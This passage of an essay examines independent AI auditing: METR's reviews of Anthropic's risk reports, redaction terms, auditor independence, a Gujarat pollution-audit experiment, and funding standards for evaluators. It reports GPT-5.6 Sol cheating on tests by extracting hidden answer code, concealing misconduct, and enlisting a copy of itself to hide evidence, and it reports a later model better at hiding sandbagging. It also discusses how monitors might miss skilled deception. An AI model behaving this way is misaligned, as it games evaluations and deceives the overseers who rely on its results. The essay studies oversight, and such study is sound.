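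The right to leave silently has a different effect from the right to redact. Suppose the auditor in the bookkeeper's example reports faithfully, but the developer cancels every unfavourable report. A favourable report that does appear still means that the model passed, so it raises belief in the model's honesty to 0.76 as before. The cost comes when no report appears. If half of all models never get an audit anyway, whether or not they are honest, the absence of a report should lower belief from 0.50 to about 0.38. A published failure would have lowered it to 0.07. (The numbers are again invented.)

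Redaction can undermine a favourable report's credibility more than an unfavourable one's, because a developer may make a mixed report favourable by removing its worst passages. This creates reporting bias even if the auditor is completely candid.

### Agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument

METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough to use. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places. Anthropic later sent a revised report, and METR (2026) published a separate review of each version in March.

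METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer. And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, before it could do all of the research.

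METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because by then it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field.

METR's agreement rests partly on separate evidence, so it is stronger support than an endorsement of Anthropic's argument would have been. Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, by contrast, would have agreed with Anthropic whatever the facts were. But someone who hears only that METR agreed with Anthropic will probably assume that METR found the company's evidence convincing.

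Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. In the May review, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report, and Anthropic had not marked the omissions as redactions for METR to comment on. A company can therefore withhold a great deal without redacting anything, by summarising its evidence.

### The note that OpenAI's lawyers had to approve

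In June 2026 METR published a note on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, to a version without safety restrictions, and to the raw chain of thought. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The measurement failed because Sol cheated so often. On its standard test setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to a task.

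| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That part of its conclusion therefore depended on OpenAI's word about those scores as well as on METR's own word.

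In a footnote, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and would not ask METR to change its conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the note as robust formal oversight.

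OpenAI's power to approve the note does little to reduce the credibility of its unfavourable parts, since a communications team has no obvious reason to want a record cheating rate published. The favourable parts, which include METR's most interesting argument, warrant more caution.

### When less visible misconduct is bad news

Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but fairly overtly, and OpenAI noticed the incidents and told METR about them. METR took this as a good sign that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to be aligned. It credited OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model, for sharing what it found, and for not training against the chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

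METR worried that if future models showed far less misconduct, they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR had also seen substantial reasoning about the test environment.

The misconduct was bad news about the model, but detecting it was evidence that the monitoring worked. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 8 cases. The monitor then catches only 2 cases in 1,000 tasks with the next model. If it still detects 80 per cent of misconduct, the new model misbehaved two or three times. If its detection rate has fallen to 20 per cent, the new model misbehaved about 10 times, as often as the old one. To tell whether the new model behaves better, a reader also has to know whether the monitor still works.

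Three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol but was far better at hiding sandbagging when told to. METR's June warning therefore applies to Astra. The drop in flags could reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both.

The reassuring half of the argument is weaker. Sol's visible faults show that OpenAI's monitoring catches faults of that kind, but a monitor that catches clumsy cheating might still miss skilful deception. METR says that traditional pre-release tests cannot establish whether models are getting better at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

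### Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered that kind of access on 12 September 2026, in an essay that called on the industry to slow down. He proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and the processes used to train them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its competitors.

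The evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted the evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it did, and to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

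Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to sample real use, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He argued that auditors who have a desk at the company and join staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

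If Chiodo is right about what auditors need, this problem is hard to avoid. He also told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. Someone has to explain what the documents mean, and the auditor may come to like the people who can. Rotating auditors or having colleagues outside the company review their work might reduce the risk, but keeping auditors away from the staff would deny them the access they need.

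Both critics also objected to the redaction terms. Chiodo said a company that, in its first proposal, reserves the right to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be more a political and commercial question than a technical one.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. Gyges also objects to METR's funding and to the free model use it accepts from developers.

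Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Another objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR's staff know this, so they have a reason to avoid offending the company even if nobody threatens them.

The last objection seems the strongest, because METR has admitted that its relationships with companies affected how it designed the Frontier Risk Report and what it chose to dispute. The May review counts against the harsher claim that METR can't criticise Anthropic at all, but its readers can't tell how many other criticisms METR decided not to make.

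### What METR found at Anthropic in November

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei wrote the essay, trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the question, from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

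Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given them. Its evidence about those models therefore came from Anthropic's records and staff, and readers relied on METR's account of both.

METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

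Two and a half people could answer one broad question in eleven weeks, but with wide uncertainty. That gives some support to Gyges' point about staffing, because Amodei's proposal would have evaluators continuously check a company's safety practices, incidents and training processes.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

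METR had read both the public and private versions of that risk report, which differed on an important point, how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

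This episode bears more directly on the value of a developer's assurances than anything else METR found that year. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was probably not a lie. But it sounded more certain than the company was, and only someone who had read both versions could have known that. If a company described honesty tests in the same way, users couldn't tell.

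### What the redaction statement adds

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the redactions before presenting its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

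METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that this table and notes elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. If METR had not been allowed to tell readers about the redactions, it would have had to publish its conclusions with only the weaker evidence. Readers might then have assumed that METR had drawn strong conclusions from little evidence, or that it had shown them everything.

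The companies' powers over METR's reports varied a good deal over the year. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its early assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

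| METR's assessment | What the company could do to METR's text | What METR said had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents, February to March | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently | Some supporting details removed, but nothing important to the conclusions unless noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approve the text, and block conclusions based on non-public information | No change to conclusions or tone |
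| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it could veto, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had less power. This is probably because METR based the October review, which it described as relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas in November it had eleven weeks of confidential data to report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

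The November terms also allow a first check on Amodei's promise that Anthropic would not redact findings for being unfavourable. Anthropic seems to have kept the promise for METR's conclusions, since METR published both its view that Anthropic's models may have crossed the early warning threshold and its criticism of the company's public wording. Edwards was also right about the evidence, because Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is at least partly a commercial reason.

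### Using a conclusion without its grounds

Readers of the November assessment can compare METR's conclusions with the evidence that Anthropic let it publish. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

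METR's overall judgement is about 2, though it would not find 1.3 or 3 surprising. That is about as uncertain as the published figures, so the redacted evidence evidently did not let METR give a much narrower range. Someone who used only the public numbers would reach a similar view of the speed, perhaps a slightly lower one.

Accepting the other findings requires more trust in METR. The index shows how fast scores rose but not why, so it gives little support to the estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) These findings warrant less confidence than the estimate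 of speed, and anyone repeating them has good reason to mention the redactions.

How far to trust METR about the redacted evidence depends on its judgement as well as its candour. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so another competent auditor might have read it differently. Readers therefore lose more than they would if Anthropic had withheld, say, a clear test result, because then they would only need to believe that METR had copied the number correctly.

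There are some grounds for trust. METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence on the same subject in May. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the result doesn't look like wishful thinking. Anthropic, which has seen everything, broadly agrees with the conclusions. But its agreement adds little, because the findings support Amodei's warning, which he had been making since September, that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

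The redaction statement also doesn't cover evidence that METR never saw. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and auditors can't ask for documents they don't know exist.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity in September, before the November assessment appeared. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because their claims about the risk of losing control are too vague to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

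Publication would give companies enough detail to copy one another's safety methods and see whether those methods work for them. Competitors find it difficult, socially and legally, to share such details in private. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry take part in setting standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from fast progress than the companies' employees.

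For users, the most relevant benefit is that outsiders could judge the auditors. If an auditor publishes only a verdict, a careful investigation and a friendly one may look the same. Once auditors publish their evidence and methods, other researchers can find out which of them are competent and willing to criticise, and companies will find it harder to get away with choosing a lenient one. Readers would still have to trust auditors not to lie outright, but they would no longer have to trust every difficult judgement. They could estimate for themselves the miss rate described in the bookkeeper's example.

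Cotra accepts that companies will need to protect some intellectual property and that full transparency is impossible. In August, METR published an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, with an appendix on its methods but without its prompts and code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is about as good as her own, but readers of the November assessment are in a much worse position.

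Anthropic's objection to publishing more has some merit. If the redacted passages would help other developers speed up their research, releasing them could increase the danger that METR was investigating. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safety methods, which everyone gains from sharing, and weakest for evidence about what makes research faster, which was the main subject of the November assessment. An audit of honesty will probably contain fewer such secrets, because a developer could publish many of the false statements its model made in tests without teaching a competitor how to train a better model.

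Legislators could also see the redacted evidence without it being made public. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked the company for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

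Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne pointed out that the need to keep information from competitors doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. The committee's members would need expert advisers to judge METR's analysis, but they could probably tell on their own whether the missing passages contain trade secrets or would merely embarrass the company. At present the public has only Anthropic's description of those passages.

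## Who pays the auditor: a pollution experiment in Gujarat and the rules for AI evaluators

METR's critics fear that an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill will be too lenient with it. This bias is hard to measure in AI because there is seldom a correct answer to compare an audit with. Economists have measured it in factory pollution audits, where a second engineer can take another reading from the same chimney.

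Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory normally chooses and pays the firm. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator stopped letting some of the factories choose or pay their auditors.

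### Second readings from the same chimneys

The old system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, while plants paid about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

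The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

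Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that airborne particles from boilers were within the legal limit at 93 per cent of control plants, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without attracting attention.

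| All pollutants, end of the second year | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Violations reported as compliance | 65% | 14% |
| Reports of compliance that were true | 66% | 92% |

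Duflo and colleagues report that false reports made up 28.8 per cent of all readings in the control group, and that this share was 23.4 percentage points lower under the new system. The other figures follow by arithmetic. The last two rows also assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. The 23.4-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the right-hand column is approximate.

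Audit quality, which DeAngelo defines as the chance that an auditor both finds and reports a breach, rose from about 0.35 to about 0.86. The experiment can't show how much of the original failure came from auditors hiding breaches they had found and how much came from neglect, such as never taking a reading.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The same firms were evidently more truthful about plants that had not hired them, so better firms choosing the new system can't explain the difference. This evidence suggests that the integrity of AI evaluators matters less than who hires them, though arguments about their independence often focus on integrity.

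In both groups, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty control plants chose not to file. Their main result changed little when they adjusted for observable differences between plants that did and didn't file.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. Some of that gap comes from a few control plants with extreme readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if those readings are capped. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's record of threatening closure or cutting off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases over ten times the limit. Truthful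 audits seem to have changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them.

### Four changes at once

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and, later, pay for accuracy as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show which of them made auditors more truthful. The best clue is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else may have changed then.

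Duflo and colleagues also doubt that any part of the reform would work alone. Without repeat readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing figures. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some checking. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring anything. Experience with the old rule supports their view. It barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the plant chose the next firm, and auditors still misreported on a large scale.

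Someone who proposes only one of these changes for AI, such as a central fund, is therefore proposing something the experiment didn't test. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who did the checking might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing nearly interchangeable work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has twelve members with different specialities, and few have Apollo's experience of testing for deception. A lottery between two or three candidates is still possible, but it would sometimes pick a team that had to spend its first weeks learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for financial audits and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year.

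The lack of an agreed way to measure honesty is a bigger obstacle. The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor because both used the same standard procedure on the same pollutant at the same outlet. But if Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute reach different conclusions about a model's honesty, one of them may have been lenient, or they may have run different tests. Cotra adds that even a good score on a published alignment test is hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model to do well on that test.

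For narrow claims, though, an AI audit could closely copy the repeat readings in Gujarat. If an auditor reports that a model misstated its work in 3 per cent of invoice tasks, a second team could rerun a random sample of the tasks and compare the model's messages with the logs. Broader claims could be checked with a method that Duflo and colleagues mention, a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The auditing games with planted flaws do almost exactly this. Whoever pays AI auditors could occasionally give them a test model, either with a known flaw or without a planted flaw, and pay more to the auditors who judged it correctly.

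However, the effect in AI evaluation probably wouldn't be the same size as in Gujarat. Auditors there worked in a market where a favourable report cost less than the measurements it was supposed to rest on, and no one has shown that an AI evaluator invented a result. AI evaluators are more likely to leave out some unflattering claims, as METR admitted doing.

### Where the evaluators' money comes from

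OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company pays for outside tests. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, either in cash or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline. No payment depends on the results. OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it released make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor bound by them would need permission to tell readers what it was paid.

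The rule against payment by results removes the crudest incentive in the Gujarat market, where a plant could make the auditor's fee depend on the report. Evaluators still have an incentive to please OpenAI, because it decides whom to invite next time.

METR declines payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of the developers' models, which Gyges counts against it. Free use seems a minor conflict if it means only that METR doesn't pay to run the tests. METR's dependence on developers for access to unreleased models is deeper, because a donor could replace a developer's money but couldn't provide those models.

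Donors may have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the funders and staff of the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman found that, with some exceptions, they belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put large sums into AI safety. Some of the billionaires behind the charities also invested in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, a funder in the network, before co-founding Guidelight, a Forum member. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to draw the chart of these ties and asks readers to report errors.

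Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an oil-spill inspector funded by a charity whose donors owned oil shares. The comparison is fair about the shares, but many of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and an evaluator who wanted to please them might look harder for deception. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their closeness to effective altruism. Because the funding could bias an evaluator in either direction, a reader can't tell from it alone which way to correct the evaluator's report. Members of such a small network are also more likely to share blind spots, which Goldman thought outsiders had little hope of seeing.

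### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum responded to such worries with a standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report.

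Two of its sections concern independence most directly. Section 2.2 requires that the "system provider" (the model's developer) has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including equity stakes and evaluation staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

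AEF-1 therefore forbids control but handles lesser ties mostly through disclosure. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't make the report more accurate. Readers of a system card that quotes the auditor in one paragraph may also never see the checklist.

The AI Evaluator Forum went further in a September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter rules out ownership or governance by leading AI companies, other significant business with them, and any reward that depends on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and be confident that they will still have funding after an unflattering report. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The letter still allows companies to pay for the evaluation itself, and it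 does not specify who would guarantee the funding.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

After the first post, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, replies that the standard is full of loopholes and ignores other fields' long experience with conflicts of interest.

The first gap is recent employment. An evaluator who left a developer last month can truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous work. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce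 report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Nothing suggests that either man slanted a finding, and former staff may be unusually good at noticing what a company leaves out. But they may also still own shares in the company, because AI companies often restrict when staff can sell them. The objection is valid, and the Forum could address it by adding a period of years to the question.

Pending job offers are more serious, because the evaluator has something to gain from pleasing the company now. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the clearest case. METR disclosed that one of the evaluators had been discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Both statements were true, but a reader who saw only the checklist would have missed the conflict.

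METR deserves credit for disclosing more than the checklist required. Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also sets a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could reasonably be read to cover job talks, and METR's disclosure may be evidence that the duty works. But that reading relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, which a checklist is supposed to make unnecessary.

METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Here, an outsider probably would. The team was small enough for one person's judgement to matter a good deal, and the redactions keep readers from checking that judgement. However, the assessment criticised Anthropic's public wording, which seems unlikely to impress a future employer. A simple rule would be for anyone in job talks to leave the evaluation.

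Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 covers control by the developer under test but not by its rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor in one funding round may have very little.

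The gap still matters, because a rival's influence would work in the opposite direction from the developer's. In the bookkeeper's example, an unfavourable report was as believable as the test behind it, since no reporter had a reason to describe a pass as a failure. An auditor controlled by a competitor would have that reason. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, they let a panel member with links to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

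Bak-Coleman imagines a founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. None of the checklist's specific questions would require the founder to disclose these ties, though the general duty to disclose arguably would. Real ties are usually less dramatic and harder to list. Gyges points out that accountants would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. In a small field whose members share offices and friends, a rule that strict might disqualify many of the people competent to do the work. It would be more practical to apply it only to whoever signs the conclusions.

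The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators may soften a report in the hope of being invited to do the next one. Disclosure doesn't help, because every evaluator who wants to keep working has the same motive. The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation but doesn't mention a right to return. Duflo and colleagues removed the incentive to soften reports by taking the choice of auditor away from the plants, but evaluators can't remove it by writing stricter rules for themselves.

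### Drawing lots, pooling the money, or insuring the loss

Random assignment addresses that motive most directly, because an auditor gains nothing from being agreeable if a lottery decides who does the next audit. With so few AI evaluators, a lottery for the main audit might often match a company with an unsuitable one. A lottery for the second team, which reruns part of the first team's tests, would be easier to arrange because the job is smaller and the methods already exist. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too familiar with a company. But the Gujarat auditors rotated too, so rotation is unlikely to help much if the company picks the next evaluator.

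A pooled fund would keep auditors from being paid directly by the companies they audit. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate and have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one body both accredit and fund evaluators.

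Like the Gujarat system, Koivula and Tlaie's plan would pay auditors centrally and have an outside party choose them. But it includes neither repeat measurements nor pay for accuracy, so it lacks the parts that would catch a careless auditor. It also depends on the companies for funding, which would first come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Unless contributions are compulsory, a company that disliked its auditors could stop paying.

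A fund also cannot give evaluators access to a developer's models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a matter of who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, and whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. A fund changes only who controls the funding. An evaluator with a guaranteed salary would have less to fear from a developer than METR does, but it would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

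The third remedy is to rely on someone who loses money if the assessment is wrong. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposed laws under which developers would select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers stake their own capital on their judgement of a model's risks. A developer could still shop around for an insurer, but one that underpriced its cover to win the business would eventually lose money on claims. An auditor that goes easy on a client doesn't face that loss, only some risk to its reputation.

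Insurance works best when losses are frequent enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to cover. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that AI's largest risks meet these conditions, because a single failure could cause damage worldwide at once, and they think insurance would need the support of strong liability laws. Insurers also may not be entirely separate from the evaluators' network, since Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

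Everyday dishonesty, such as a false report about invoices, is harder to insure than its small, common losses suggest, because an undetected lie leads to no claims. If the bookkeeper never learns that the model skipped fifteen invoices, nobody files a claim, and the insurer has no reason to charge the developer more.

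## When the tested model is not the one that answers: Llama 4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

Better pay and stricter rules could make auditors more truthful about the models they examine, but users may be getting answers from a different model. In the bookkeeper's example, allowing for a 0.1 probability that the models differed lowered belief in the model's honesty only from 0.69 to 0.67, but that probability was invented. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, a true report described something other than what many users received. Each time, the company had mentioned the difference somewhere in its own documents, so all three cases could have happened without any intent to deceive.

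### The Llama 4 that people voted for

LMArena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and an entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed that this entry was the released model. Those who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

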